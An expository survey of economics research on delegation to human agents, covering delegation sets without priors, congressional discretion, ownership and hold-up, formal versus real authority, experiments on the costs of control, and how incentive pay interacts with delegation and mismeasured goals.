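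Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon (2024), in *Delegation with Endogenous States*, considered effort that changes the situation itself. Their agent always learns θ without effort and agrees with the principal about what to do once θ is known, but would rather work less. For example, a manager who works hard at opening a branch attracts more customers, and then decides how many staff to hire. If head office requires a minimum number of staff, a manager who doesn't work hard will have too many staff for the number of customers, so managers will work harder to avoid that.

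The best limit depends on what the effort does. If hard work makes a low θ more likely, the principal should set a ceiling. If careful recruitment makes a team more evenly balanced between two kinds of skill, the principal should forbid the manager from assigning nearly everyone to the same kind of job. A gap is useful when effort makes results more extreme. For example, a mayor might want an official to attempt a new project, which could turn out very well or very badly, when adapting an old one of middling quality would be easier. The mayor can allow only generous funding or none, so that a middling project never gets the budget that suits it. This gap removes the choices that suit the results of low effort, whereas Szalay's removes those that suit an uninformed agent.

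Gerardi and colleagues found cases in which a principal who wants more effort should allow more discretion. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a minimum staffing rule alone whether head office considers the manager lazy or worries that the manager prefers small branches.

### When nobody knows the odds

A company entering a new market may have no idea how likely each value of θ is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal that knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1 and wants to minimize its largest possible regret. Regret here is the principal's expected loss compared with how it would have done if it had known θ.

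A fixed set of permitted actions does not help much. Suppose the set includes some action x between b and 1 + b. When θ is x − b, the agent will choose x and the principal will lose b². The principal can instead fix the action at 1/2, but then it loses 1/4 if θ is 0 or 1. A set with no actions between b and 1 + b does no better. The best guarantee from a fixed rule is therefore the smaller of b² and 1/4, which the principal can get by giving full freedom when b is below 1/2 and no freedom when b is above. The cap at 1 − b has the same worst loss as full freedom, b², but often does better.

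The principal can improve the guarantee by choosing the permitted set at random. In an example from He and colleagues, b = 1/2. The principal orders the action 1/4 with probability 1/3, and lets the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1 with probability 2/3. The order works well when θ is low and badly when it is high, and letting the agent choose does the reverse. The expected loss is 3/16, or about 0.188, when θ is 0, 1/2 or 1, and is lower for every other θ. Any fixed rule would risk a loss of 0.25.

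In the best random rule, one default action is always available:

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)).

The principal never permits anything between the default, a₀, and 2b − a₀. Above this gap, it sometimes permits a range whose lower and upper limits it draws at random. The largest expected loss is a₀². With b = 1/2, a₀ is about 0.408, the gap extends to about 0.592, and the largest expected loss is about 0.166.

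The gap keeps the agent willing to choose the default when θ is 0. The agent then wants 0.5 and would choose any available action closer to 0.5 than the default of 0.408. The next action allowed, 0.592, is exactly as far from 0.5, so the agent is willing to keep the default. As θ rises, the agent becomes willing to choose an action above the gap. He and colleagues proved that no other system could offer a better guarantee, even one that used a lottery based on the agent's report. The same rule is best if the principal knows only the largest bias the agent might have.

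A company could apply the rule in stages. Head office would announce a randomly drawn minimum for a larger project, and the manager would either keep the default budget or apply for more. A lottery would then decide whether to approve the application, and a successful manager could choose any amount within the range. The paper compares this to the review stages that companies use for large investments, and suggests that such rules could help explain why firms tend to invest either very little or a lot.

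The resemblance is only partial, because a real review board is supposed to judge the project. Under the random rule, head office would sometimes have to refuse money to a manager whose application had just shown that the market was promising. The benefit is also tiny unless the bias is large, so a lottery would be hard to justify for our head office. The rule reduces the worst loss by a third when b is 1/2, by about 5 percent when b is 0.25, and by roughly a hundredth of a percent when b is 0.1. Our head office's default would be about $600 below $10 million, and the gap above it would be about $1,200.

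The result also depends on the principal knowing almost nothing. He and colleagues cite other work in which the principal knows the average value of θ, and the best rule is again an unbroken range or a random choice among such ranges.

### Discretion in American legislation

Legislatures also set permitted ranges. A farm law might let an agency set price supports anywhere between 60 and 90 percent of parity, a benchmark price for crops. A law that set the limit for benzene in workplace air at one part per million would leave the agency no choice. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) uses these examples to introduce a test of how much discretion the US Congress gives the executive branch.

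Epstein and O'Halloran compared Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Writing the details of a law takes time and expertise, and gives committees a chance to trade favours. Leaving the details to an agency risks a policy that Congress does not want. If Congress weighs these drawbacks, it should delegate less to a president from the other party and more on complicated subjects, in line with the two standard predictions. Epstein and O'Halloran were arguing against writers who believed that Congress delegates to avoid hard choices and blame, and who wanted courts to enforce the nondelegation doctrine, the principle that Congress may not hand over its power to make law.

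Their data covered 257 important laws from 1947 to 1992. They scored each law by the share of its major provisions that gave discretion to the executive. They then checked for fourteen kinds of constraint, such as spending limits, expiry dates, public hearings and duties to report, and reduced the score in proportion to the number present. A law that gave discretion in half of its major provisions and contained seven of the fourteen constraints would score 0.25.

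The average law delegated in 28 percent of its provisions and had a final score of 0.18. Twenty-five laws gave the executive no discretion, including the Internal Revenue Code of 1954, which had seventy-one major provisions. Only nine laws scored above 0.5. Congress kept tight control of taxes, social security and the minimum wage, and gave the executive much more discretion in defence, health and environmental policy. This counts against the view that Congress delegates mainly to avoid controversy, since few subjects are more controversial than taxes.

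When one party controlled the presidency and the other controlled at least one chamber of Congress, laws scored about 0.04 lower on discretion, a sizeable difference when the average is 0.18. Laws gave the executive more discretion if they came from committees that held more hearings, which Epstein and O'Halloran used as a sign of complexity. They also gave more discretion if they came from committees whose majority-party members were out of line with their party as a whole.

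These results support both predictions about how much freedom to give, but they provide little evidence about caps and gaps. The evidence is also only correlational. Average discretion was high in the 1960s and low in the 1980s, when divided government was common, and the regressions did not separately control for changes over time. Some periods did not fit the pattern. Congress gave relatively little discretion during Carter's presidency, although his party controlled it, and a good deal during Nixon's first term, although his party did not. Committees may also hold many hearings on a subject because it is contentious, whether or not it is complicated.

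More seriously, the score combines discretion with accountability. A spending limit narrows what an agency may do, while a duty to report makes the agency explain its choices without narrowing them. Yet both lower the score by the same amount. A law that delegated in every provision but attached all fourteen constraints would score zero, as would a law that delegated nothing. Epstein and O'Halloran found that the share of provisions that delegated stayed fairly constant over the period while the constraints increased. The fall in their measure of discretion may therefore partly reflect greater accountability rather than a narrower range of choices.

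Bolton and Thrower (2015) say there are few tests of these theories because discretion is hard to measure. Lavertu (2013) calls the share of provisions that delegate an imperfect measure, but by far the best available for comparing a wide range of issues in Congress. In *Delegating Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran also looked at whether individual members vote to delegate more often when the president is from their own party, and whether a divided government gives power to agencies further from the president's control.

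More recent legislation seems to fit the pattern. Farhang (2021) finds that in the era of polarized parties and divided government, Congress has increasingly designed laws to limit the power of agencies and the president. It has also written more detailed regulatory policy when it relied on lawsuits and courts to enforce the law, instead of or alongside an agency.

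## Who decides when the contract is silent

However carefully a principal sets the range of permitted choices, some decisions will come up that no rule or contract covers. The parties can still agree in advance on who will make them.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, give the example of a publisher that has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The publisher later learns that another print run would be profitable, but the contract has no clause about one. The decision belongs to whoever owns the printing press. The right to decide what the contract leaves open is a residual control right, and Grossman and Hart more or less define owning an asset as having all such rights over it. How a company pays people is therefore weak evidence of who is in control. An insurance company can pay commission to both employees and independent agents.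 For Grossman and Hart, the important difference is that an independent agent owns the client list and an employee does not.

### Ownership and hold-up

Suppose the manager of a coal mine has an idea for mining coal more cheaply. Developing it costs the manager 6, in effort and money that no court could measure, and creates a gain of 10. But the idea is useless unless the owner agrees to reorganize the mine.

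If the neighbouring power plant owns the mine, the manager needs the plant's permission to use the idea. By then the manager has spent 6 developing it and cannot get that back, so the two sides bargain only over the gain of 10. If they split it evenly, the manager gets 5 and loses 1 overall. A manager who foresees this will not develop the idea, and the two sides together lose a net gain of 4. If the manager owns the mine and can use the idea without the plant's help, the manager keeps all 10 and so develops the idea.

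Economists call this hold-up. One party can refuse to go along, and it uses that power to take part of the value that the other party's investment created. The plant could prevent this by promising the manager 7, but no court could enforce a promise to pay for "a good idea". The plant can also be held up. In the high-ash coal example, Hart points out that an independent mine can demand a very high price for switching to cleaner coal, so the plant may hesitate to depend on the mine in the first place.

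Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, sets out the general version. Let u be what an investment is worth if the two sides reach a deal, and v what it is worth to the investor if they don't, using only the assets that the investor owns. If they split the gain from a deal evenly, the investor receives

v + ½(u − v) = ½u + ½v.

In the mine example, u is 10, and v is 0 for a manager who owns nothing and 10 for one who owns the mine. Investments are usually worth less outside the relationship, so even owners tend to invest too little. If the manager owned the mine but could get only 8 from the idea without the plant, they would receive 9 and so would not develop the idea if it cost 9.5.

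Giving the mine to the manager also takes it away from the plant, which has its own investments to make. Suppose the plant can spend 6 on a boiler designed for this mine's coal, and the boiler creates a gain of 14. Half of that is 7, so the plant will buy the boiler whether or not it owns the mine. The manager should therefore own the mine, even though the plant's investment is more valuable. If the boiler created a gain of only 10, each side would invest only if it owned the mine, so one of the two investments would not be made.

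Hart and Moore extended the theory to many assets and many workers in 1990. The extended theory predicts that assets that are useless without each other should have the same owner. If the mine is worthless without a railway line and different people own the two, neither owner can do anything alone, so owning just one gives little protection. Giving both to one person strengthens that person's incentive and takes almost nothing from the other.

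The theory also answers an old puzzle about why firms don't keep growing. Grossman and Hart argue that a merger can do harm because the new owner cannot commit to stepping in only when it helps. Residual rights are by definition powers that nobody could list in advance. The manager knows this and invests less. If the owner could make that commitment, a merger would apparently never do harm, because a company could buy its supplier, keep the same manager and prices, pay the manager the supplier's profit, and step in only when that would help.

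The exact predictions are less secure than the general idea. Moore worries about de Meza and Lockwood's finding (1998) that the predictions can change radically under a different theory of bargaining. Suppose the manager owns the mine and could get 4 from the idea without the plant. Under Moore's formula, the manager receives 7 and invests. But perhaps the ability to get 4 elsewhere only means that the manager will refuse any offer below 4. Then an even split of the 10 already gives the manager 5, so owning the mine adds nothing, and the manager doesn't invest. Hart also notes that ownership is of little use to the plant if only the present manager can run the mine.

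Parties can also make control depend on events. Under an ordinary debt contract, the manager stays in charge as long as the mine makes its payments. If it misses one, control passes to the investor, who can replace the manager or sell the mine. A court can easily verify a missed payment, even if it could never judge the manager's decisions. Hart cites Kaplan and Strömberg's finding (2003) that venture capital contracts shift control in a similar way, typically leaving it with the manager when the company does well.

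Hart, Shleifer and Vishny applied the theory to prisons in 1997. A private operator may hire cheaper, less well-trained guards where the contract allows it, but it also has more reason to invent a good rehabilitation programme. They concluded that private ownership is probably a bad idea for maximum security prisons, where the quality of guards is especially important.

### Formal and real authority

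A principal who doesn't know what to choose gains little from the right to decide. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over what it does.

In their model, head office and a manager must choose one of several projects, or none. The projects all look the same at first. Head office's favourite is worth B to head office, and the manager's favourite is worth b to the manager. If the manager's favourite is chosen, head office gets αB on average, and if head office's favourite is chosen, the manager gets βb. α and β, which are above 0 and at most 1, measure how well each side does when the other gets its way. Some projects are so bad that neither side would want to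 pick a project blindly.

Both sides then do research. Head office learns what every project is worth with probability E, at a cost of g_P(E). The manager learns the same with probability e, at a cost of g_A(e). A side whose research fails learns nothing. The side without the right to decide can recommend a project, and the other side chooses. The manager's wage is fixed.

Suppose head office has formal authority. If its research succeeds, it picks its own favourite, whatever the manager recommends. If its research fails and the manager's succeeds, it approves the manager's proposal, because αB is better than nothing and a blind choice could be disastrous. In that case the manager has real authority. The expected payoffs are

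Head office: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

Manager: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e).

Each side does more research until the cost of a little more equals the benefit:

(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E) and (1 − E)b = g_A′(e).

The second condition explains the loss of initiative. The manager's research affects the outcome only when head office has learned nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. The better informed head office is, the less reason the manager has to find anything out.

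Now suppose head office gives the manager an irrevocable right to choose. The manager picks b when informed, and otherwise follows head office's advice. The payoffs become

Head office: eαB + (1 − e)EB − g_P(E)

Manager: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g_A(e),

and the conditions for effort become

(1 − e)B = g_P′(E) and (1 − βE)b = g_A′(e).

The manager works harder than before, because head office can no longer overrule a well-informed choice. Head office does less research, since it can use what it learns only when the manager has learned nothing.

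Suppose, for example, that head office already knows enough from experience to be informed half the time, so E is 0.5 under either arrangement. Let B and b both be 1, β be 0.3, and the manager's cost of effort be e². The manager chooses e = 0.25 if head office decides, and e rises to 0.425 if the manager decides. Head office's expected payoffs, leaving out the cost of its own research, are as follows.

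| α | Head office decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

When α is 0.9, head office would lose only about 0.01 by giving up control if the manager worked no harder than before, and the manager's extra effort more than makes up for this by adding 0.07. When α is 0.5, head office loses 0.06 by giving up control and the extra effort adds nothing, because an informed manager brings head office the same average of 0.5 as an uninformed one who has to ask for advice. Keeping control and giving it up are equally good for head office when α is about 0.71.

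When head office audits the accounts for embezzlement, stricter checking should improve behaviour, because everybody knows in advance what counts as wrong. But it can weaken effort in Aghion and Tirole's model, where nobody knows at the start which project is right and the manager's job is to find out.

Head office may also delegate a decision simply because the manager cares about it. An employee who can choose what to wear, for example, will accept a slightly lower wage or give way on something else. With efforts held fixed, Aghion and Tirole find that head office should keep the decisions where its loss from letting the manager choose, B(1 − α), is large compared with the manager's loss from letting head office choose, b(1 − β), and delegate the rest. They think this fits companies' usual practice of centralizing advertising and union negotiations, which affect the whole firm, and leaving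 purchasing to the divisions.

Authority also affects what the manager is willing to report. Suppose the manager learns something early that would make head office's research easier. Under head office's control, the manager gains from passing it on only if β is greater than e. Otherwise the manager does better to keep head office ignorant and hope it approves the proposal. A manager with the right to decide never loses by sharing such information, because head office cannot use it to overrule the manager. So in this model, protecting an agent from being overruled can make it more open with the principal, which helps accountability. Aghion and Tirole doubt that the result would hold so generally if the manager could bargain for money. An independent manager might then hide that the two sides want the same project, to be paid for agreeing to it.

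### Promises not to overrule

Head office may not be able to give the manager an irrevocable right. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argued in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) that a boss inside a firm can always reverse a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. The boss can only promise not to use it, and the promise is believable only if the boss would lose more in the future by breaking it than they would gain today. To transfer authority formally, the firm would have to sell the unit.

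The earlier numbers show roughly how patient head office must be. Suppose α is 0.9, a new project comes up every year, and head office promises never to overrule the manager. If the manager believes the promise, head office expects 0.67 a year. One year, head office learns that its own favourite project is worth 1 and the manager's is worth 0.9. Overruling the manager would gain it 0.1 at once, but the manager would then stop believing the promise, and head office would expect only 0.61 in every later year. It should keep its word if it values next year's results at least 64 percent as much as this year's.

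Baker, Gibbons and Murphy stress that head office's temptation to overrule the manager depends on what head office knows. If the manager's favourite option is worth 0.99 to head office nine times out of ten and 0.09 the tenth time, its average value is still 0.9. But when head office can see that it is facing the tenth case, it gains 0.91 by overruling the manager, and it will keep its promise only if it values next year at least about 94 percent as much as this year. If it cannot tell the cases apart, it has much less reason to interfere.

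A more modest promise works better here. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior who deals with many subordinates can build a reputation for overruling them only in important matters. If head office overrules the manager only in the tenth case, the manager's effort falls slightly, from 0.425 to about 0.41, and head office's expected payoff rises to 0.68, which is higher than if it gave up control or kept it in full. The remaining temptation to interfere is tiny. However, the manager must be able to tell afterwards whether head office had a good reason to step in, because otherwise head office could call every case important.

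Making it harder to intervene has a similar effect. A company can let a manager start projects without approval but keep the right to stop them later. Stopping a project already under way is expensive, so head office will do it only if the project is bad enough. Aghion and Tirole compare this to impeachment, which lets a legislature remove a president, but only with great difficulty.

Head office can also make itself too busy to interfere. Suppose it can be informed half the time about one manager's projects, or a quarter of the time about each of two managers' projects. With a second manager, each expects less interference and raises effort from 0.25 to 0.375. The second manager adds about 0.39 to head office's payoff, but would have added only 0.23 if nobody had worked harder. If a manager costs 0.3 to employ, the second one is worth hiring only because head office becomes overstretched.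 Aghion and Tirole define overload as having so many subordinates that one more would lose money if everyone's behaviour stayed the same. They show that in their model the best number of subordinates always involves some overload. They remark that a boss's promise to play golf instead of checking would not be believable, because the boss could come back from the golf course. Urgent decisions have much the same effect as overload, because a superior with little time checks a proposal only briefly before approving it.

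Neither overload nor reputation gives the manager independence. If head office reduces its own workload, or a new chief executive does not care about the old one's reputation, the manager's real authority can disappear without any change to the contract.

### Why principals keep control

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested Aghion and Tirole's model on students in Zurich. A principal and an agent saw 36 cards on a screen. One was face up and paid each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's favourite and the rest paid nothing. The principal first chose whether to keep the right to pick the card or give it irrevocably to the agent. Each person then chose a probability of learning what all the cards were, in steps of 5 percent, and paid more for higher probabilities. The person without the right to pick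 could recommend a card. The students played ten rounds and changed partners between rounds.

Everyone earned 40 points from their own favourite card, and the four versions of the game differed in how much people earned from the other side's favourite. A principal who cared only about expected earnings should have kept control when the agent's favourite was worth 20 points to the principal, and delegated when it was worth 35.

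| Principal's points from agent's favourite | Agent's points from principal's favourite | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation | Principal's average earnings, control kept | Principal's average earnings, control delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 0% | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 100% | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

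The results closely matched much of the model. Informed people with the right to decide almost always chose their own favourite, and uninformed ones followed the other side's recommendation about 95 percent of the time. Principals delegated more often when they had more to gain from it. But most of those who should have delegated did not, and they earned considerably less than those who did.

The earnings alone do not prove that keeping control was a mistake, because the principals who delegated chose to do so and may have played differently in other ways. Fehr and colleagues therefore asked principals how much effort they expected from the agent under each arrangement. Based on these expectations, 92 percent of the decisions to keep control in the last version of the game were unprofitable, assuming the principal would have chosen the best effort after delegating. If the principal had instead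 made no effort after delegating, 75 percent would still have been unprofitable. Practice helped only a little. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, principals delegated 56.5 percent of the time in the last 25 rounds.

Part of the reason seems to be that principals dislike being overruled. Once a principal has delegated, the agent's favourite card pays the principal the same whether or not the principal knew of a better one. Yet principals who had known of a better card and seen the agent ignore them were less likely to delegate in the next round. In another version of the experiment, principals could learn nothing after delegating, so the agent could not overrule them. They delegated significantly more often in that version, although delegating was less profitable. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people want to avoid regret. A principal who delegates and sees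 the agent pass over the better card knows exactly how much more they could have earned.

The right to decide also changed people's effort more than the theory predicts. Those with control worked harder than was in their own interest. Between 30 and 50 percent of those without it, depending on the version of the experiment, made no effort, even though a small effort cost very little and was nearly always worthwhile. So the loss of initiative in Aghion and Tirole's model was larger in the laboratory. This makes delegation more valuable to principals whose interests are close to the agent's, yet they were the ones who delegated too little.

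### The hidden costs of control

A principal can also restrict an agent without taking over the decision. In models of delegation sets, a limit does not change what the agent wants, so a rule that forbids only very bad choices should never do harm. Falk and Kosfeld tested something close to this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). An agent received 120 points and could give some to a principal, who got 2 points for each point given. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the agent free or require a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the experiment. An agent who cared only about money would give as little as possible, so principals should always have required the minimum.

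Agents gave 12.2 points on average when the principal imposed a minimum of 5, and 25.1 when the principal chose not to impose it. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 17.5 and 23.0. With a minimum of 20, the difference almost disappeared, at 25.4 and 26.7, because the rule forced the least generous agents to give so much more. Most principals seem to have expected something like this, since about seven in ten chose not to impose a minimum of 5 or 10, and about half chose not to impose a minimum of 20.

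Many of the agents who gave less said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which the experimenters, not the principal, imposed a minimum of 10. Agents then gave considerably more than when the principal had chosen the same minimum. They apparently objected to the principal's decision to control them, and much less to the limit. A company might therefore lose less goodwill over a spending rule that the law requires than over an identical one that head office wrote for a particular manager.

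Later results suggest that the effect is real but smaller. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2025; first appeared in 2012) repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants. It largely confirmed that some agents give less when the principal controls them, but this loss usually didn't outweigh what the principal gained by forcing selfish agents to give something. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as "mixed".

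Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire about imaginary workplaces that Falk and Kosfeld had used. Participants gave similar answers to those in the original study, saying that control would reduce their motivation, even though it had done less damage when they played for money. In a further experiment, 228 participants received a flat fee whatever they chose, and the hidden costs of control did outweigh its benefits. Surveys that ask employees how they would react to a new rule may therefore overstate how much the rule would reduce effort.

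## Rewarding results instead of dictating methods

A principal can influence an agent without restricting its choices. Head office can let the manager choose a method and tie the manager's pay to the results. Most of the models in the last two sections ruled this out by assuming that the wage was fixed or that payments could not depend on the agent's choice. Once head office can pay for results, how much freedom to give the manager becomes hard to separate from how to hold the manager accountable.

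### Risk and incentive pay

The standard objection to paying for results is that they depend partly on luck. Suppose profit equals the manager's effort e plus a random amount that is zero on average and has variance σ². The manager gets a salary plus a share β of the profit, and so works until the personal cost of adding another dollar of profit reaches β. Let C″ be the rate at which that cost rises with effort, and let r be the manager's aversion to risk.

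A slightly larger share increases effort in proportion to 1/C″, and each extra unit of effort creates a net gain of 1 − β. But it also makes the manager's pay less certain, and head office must compensate the manager for this at a rate of rσ²β. The best share balances the two:

β = 1/(1 + rC″σ²).

If C″ and rσ² are both 1, the manager should get half the profit. If the variance is four times as large, the share falls to a fifth. The theory therefore predicts that firms in riskier settings will use less incentive pay.

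Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, collected tests of this prediction. Studies of executives mostly compared the volatility of a company's returns with the share of the company the executive held. Studies of sharecroppers used the share of the crop the farmer kept. Studies of retail and service chains used whether the company franchised its outlets, since a franchisee keeps most of what the outlet earns, while the manager of a company-owned store gets mainly a salary.

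| Group | Less incentive pay where risk is higher | More incentive pay where risk is higher | No significant relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 3 studies | 3 studies | 5 studies |
| Sharecroppers | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Franchising | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Only the executive studies support the theory at all, and they are evenly split. One possible explanation is that people sort themselves into jobs. Prendergast mentions Ackerberg and Botticini's argument that the farmers who mind risk least may grow the riskiest crops. Their contracts would then give them a large share of a risky harvest, even if every landlord followed the formula exactly.

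### Canada and Armenia

Prendergast's own explanation is that uncertainty also affects how much freedom the agent has. His example is a construction firm with projects in Canada and Armenia. The firm knows how to do business in Canada, so it makes most of the decisions itself, checks that the project manager carries them out, and pays a salary with a small bonus. It knows very little about Armenia, so it leaves most decisions there to the manager and ties the manager's pay to the project's profit, because it has no other good way to judge the manager's work. The formula predicts that pay would depend less on profit in Armenia, since luck makes profit a worse guide to the manager's effort there.

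Some invented numbers show when each arrangement is better. Suppose the right method for a project yields 100 and any other method yields 40. The local manager knows which is right. Head office can cheaply check that the manager is working hard and using a prescribed method, but measuring the results well enough to base pay on them costs 20. If head office dictates the method and is right with probability p, it expects

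40 + 60p.

If head office lets the manager choose the method and pays for results, it gets 100 − 20 = 80. Dictating the method is better only if head office picks the right one more than two times in three. Dictating yields 94 in Canada, where head office might be right nine times in ten, but only 60 in Armenia, where three methods might look equally promising.

Head office could also pay the manager a fixed salary and let them choose the method. But managers have favourite methods, perhaps because they find them more interesting or familiar, and a manager whose pay doesn't depend on results will use the favourite. If that preference has no connection with profit, the favourite will be the right method one time in three, and the project will again yield 60 on average. Freedom without accountability for results is then no better than guessing, even though the manager knows which method is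 right.

A small share of the profit may be enough to change the manager's choice. If using the favourite method is worth 3 to the manager and the right method adds 60 to the profit, any share above 5 percent makes the right method more attractive.

In Prendergast's model, the loss from guessing which method is best depends on how much the methods differ in value. If the values of two methods vary independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of σ, the better one is worth σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, more than the average. With three methods, the best is worth about 0.85σ more. If measuring results costs 20 more than watching the manager work, and the manager's preference for a favourite is negligible, head office should pay for results when σ is above about 35 with two methods, or about 24 with three. Complex jobs, which give a worker many ways to spend the day, should therefore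 have more incentive pay.

When uncertainty is moderate, the best arrangement can be a small delegation set. Head office forbids the least promising method, lets the manager choose from the others, and checks only that the manager is working.

Rao's 1971 study of farmers in Andhra Pradesh, India, fits this account. Tobacco yields were much less certain than rice yields, yet tobacco farmers were more likely to pay a fixed rent, which left them with all the profit and all the risk. Rao argued that this was because tobacco farmers had more decisions to make. Land that suited rice was usually unsuitable for anything else, so rice farmers could do little when prices changed.

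The evidence on franchising also fits. All eight studies that Prendergast lists found that companies franchised more often when outlets were hard to supervise, for instance because they were far from headquarters. Lafontaine found in 1992 that companies franchised more where the risk of failure was higher, but that risk had no statistically significant relationship with the royalty rate among franchised outlets. This is roughly what we would expect if risk affects pay mainly through the decision to delegate.

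Other models give different results on how freedom relates to pay. In *Delegation and Incentives*, Bester and Krähmer study an agent whose effort depends on the bonus and the chosen project. They find that the need to motivate effort makes the principal less willing to let the agent choose the project. If the principal cannot make the agent bear losses, it should never delegate the choice. Roider, in *Delegation, Risk, and Project Scope*, agrees with Prendergast that risk can favour delegation, but for another reason. An agent who dislikes risk and controls the later decisions can make the project safer, and the principal may want to allow this to encourage effort.

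### Tests that measure delegation

Most studies in Prendergast's survey had no data on how much freedom the workers had. If uncertainty leads firms to delegate, and delegation leads them to pay for results, a study that doesn't account for delegation could easily miss that risk discourages firms from paying for results. That effect should be clearer among workers with equal authority.

*An Empirical Analysis of Risk, Incentives and The Delegation of Worker Authority* (DeVaro and Kurtulus, 2011) tested this with data from a 1998 survey of British workplaces. Workers with more authority were more likely to have incentive pay, and riskier workplaces gave workers more authority. The evidence that risk reduces incentive pay became stronger once DeVaro and Kurtulus controlled for authority. So the standard formula and Prendergast's argument may both be right, with the two effects partly cancelling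 out in the raw data.

The kind of uncertainty also matters. *Uncertainty, Task Environment, and Organization Design* (Ben-Ner, Kong and Lluis, 2011), a study of 530 Minnesota firms, separates uncertainty about the work itself from uncertainty about the market. It measures task uncertainty by how complex, variable and non-routine the main employees' tasks were, and market uncertainty by how much income in the industry fluctuated. Firms with more difficult tasks delegated more decisions, and they used more incentive pay only because they delegated more. Market fluctuations had little effect on delegation or incentive pay. For example, a waiter can find out what an unusual customer wants but cannot do anything about a fall in demand for restaurant meals.

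*Price Delegation and Performance Pay* (Lo, Dessein and colleagues, 2016) measures freedom most precisely, by the largest discount a salesperson may offer without asking a supervisor, such as 10 percent. It uses a survey of 261 manufacturers of industrial equipment, each of which answered questions about one salesperson. These salespeople earn commission on revenue, because profit margins are harder to measure and easier to manipulate.

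Commission on revenue gives a salesperson a reason to set prices too low. Suppose the machine costs 20 to make, and the salesperson knows only that the customer values it at between 30 and 100, with every value equally likely. On average, a price of 50 brings in the most revenue, but a price of 60 brings in the most profit. A salesperson who knows exactly what the customer will pay has no such conflict, because charging that amount maximizes both revenue and profit. In the model of Lo and colleagues, a higher commission makes the salesperson work harder to learn what the customer will pay, which makes it safer for the firm to allow larger discounts.

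The data supported this. In the most cautious of their main estimates, a commission rate one percentage point higher was associated with a maximum discount 2.87 points larger. More experienced and skilled salespeople also had more freedom. Firms tended to allow smaller discounts when technology changed quickly or industry demand fluctuated, although this result was not always statistically significant. Lo and colleagues suggest that headquarters may know more than the salesperson about such trends. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to delegate only if the agent is better placed than the principal to resolve it.

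In Prendergast's account, a firm delegates first and then chooses the pay to match. These manufacturers mostly did the reverse, setting one commission plan for a whole group of salespeople and then deciding how much freedom each one had to offer discounts. In both accounts, freedom and payment for results went together. The study is a survey from one point in time, however, so its estimates could still reflect some unmeasured difference between firms.

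Delegation and incentives do not always go together. DeVaro and Prasad (2013), in *The Relationship Between Delegation and Incentives Across Occupations*, found a positive relationship in simple jobs but a negative one in complex jobs, which fits poorly with Prendergast's prediction about complexity. In their explanation, one performance measure must influence both which tasks a worker chooses and how hard the worker tries. If the tasks differ enough in risk and return, and the measure is a noisy indicator of effort, a worker with more freedom should have weaker incentives.

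Laboratory evidence also supports part of the standard formula. In an experiment by Corgnet and Hernán-González, in *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, principals lowered performance pay and raised fixed pay when output was a noisier guide to effort. But the agents then produced substantially more despite their weaker incentives, which standard theory does not predict.

### When the measure is not the goal

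All of this assumes that the principal can measure something close to what it wants. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes three companies that could not. Heinz paid its division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before, and the managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and prepaying for services. Dun & Bradstreet paid its salespeople commission only when a customer bought a larger subscription than last time, and it faced lawsuits alleging that the salespeople had exaggerated how much customers had used the service. Sears paid its mechanics according to the profit on repairs, and the mechanics talked customers into repairs they didn't need.

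Suppose head office wants its manager to increase both sales and customer goodwill. Let e₁ be the manager's effort on sales and e₂ the effort on goodwill. The company gains e₁ + e₂, and the effort costs the manager ½(e₁² + e₂²). If head office could reward both at their full value, the manager would choose e₁ = e₂ = 1. That would create a value of 2 at a cost of 1, leaving a surplus of 1 for the two parties to share.

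If head office can measure only sales and rewards them at their full value, the manager chooses e₁ = 1 and e₂ = 0. The manager puts the right amount of effort into sales but none into goodwill, so the surplus is ½, half of what was attainable.

Now suppose the manager can also increase measured sales by damaging goodwill, for example by pressing customers to buy things they will regret. Let the measure be e₁ − 0.5e₂. With a bonus rate of β, the manager chooses e₁ = β and e₂ = −0.5β, and the surplus is

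0.5β − 0.625β².

The best bonus rate is 0.4, which gives a surplus of 0.1, a tenth of what was attainable. A bonus at the full rate of 1 would give a surplus of −0.125, so the company would do better with no bonus. This happens even without luck or risk, because the measure rewards the wrong behavior and a stronger incentive produces more of it.

Baker's 1992 model, which Baker and colleagues build on, shows the same thing for a manager with one task whose effect on the measure varies from day to day. Suppose that on half of days, work raises the measure by twice what it is worth to the company, and on the other half it doesn't affect the measure. The manager knows which kind of day it is. If the bonus rate is 1, the manager works twice as hard as is worthwhile on the first kind of day and not at all on the second. With the same cost of effort as before, this creates no surplus. If the rate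 is ½, the manager does the right amount of work on the first kind of day and still none on the second, which achieves half the attainable surplus.

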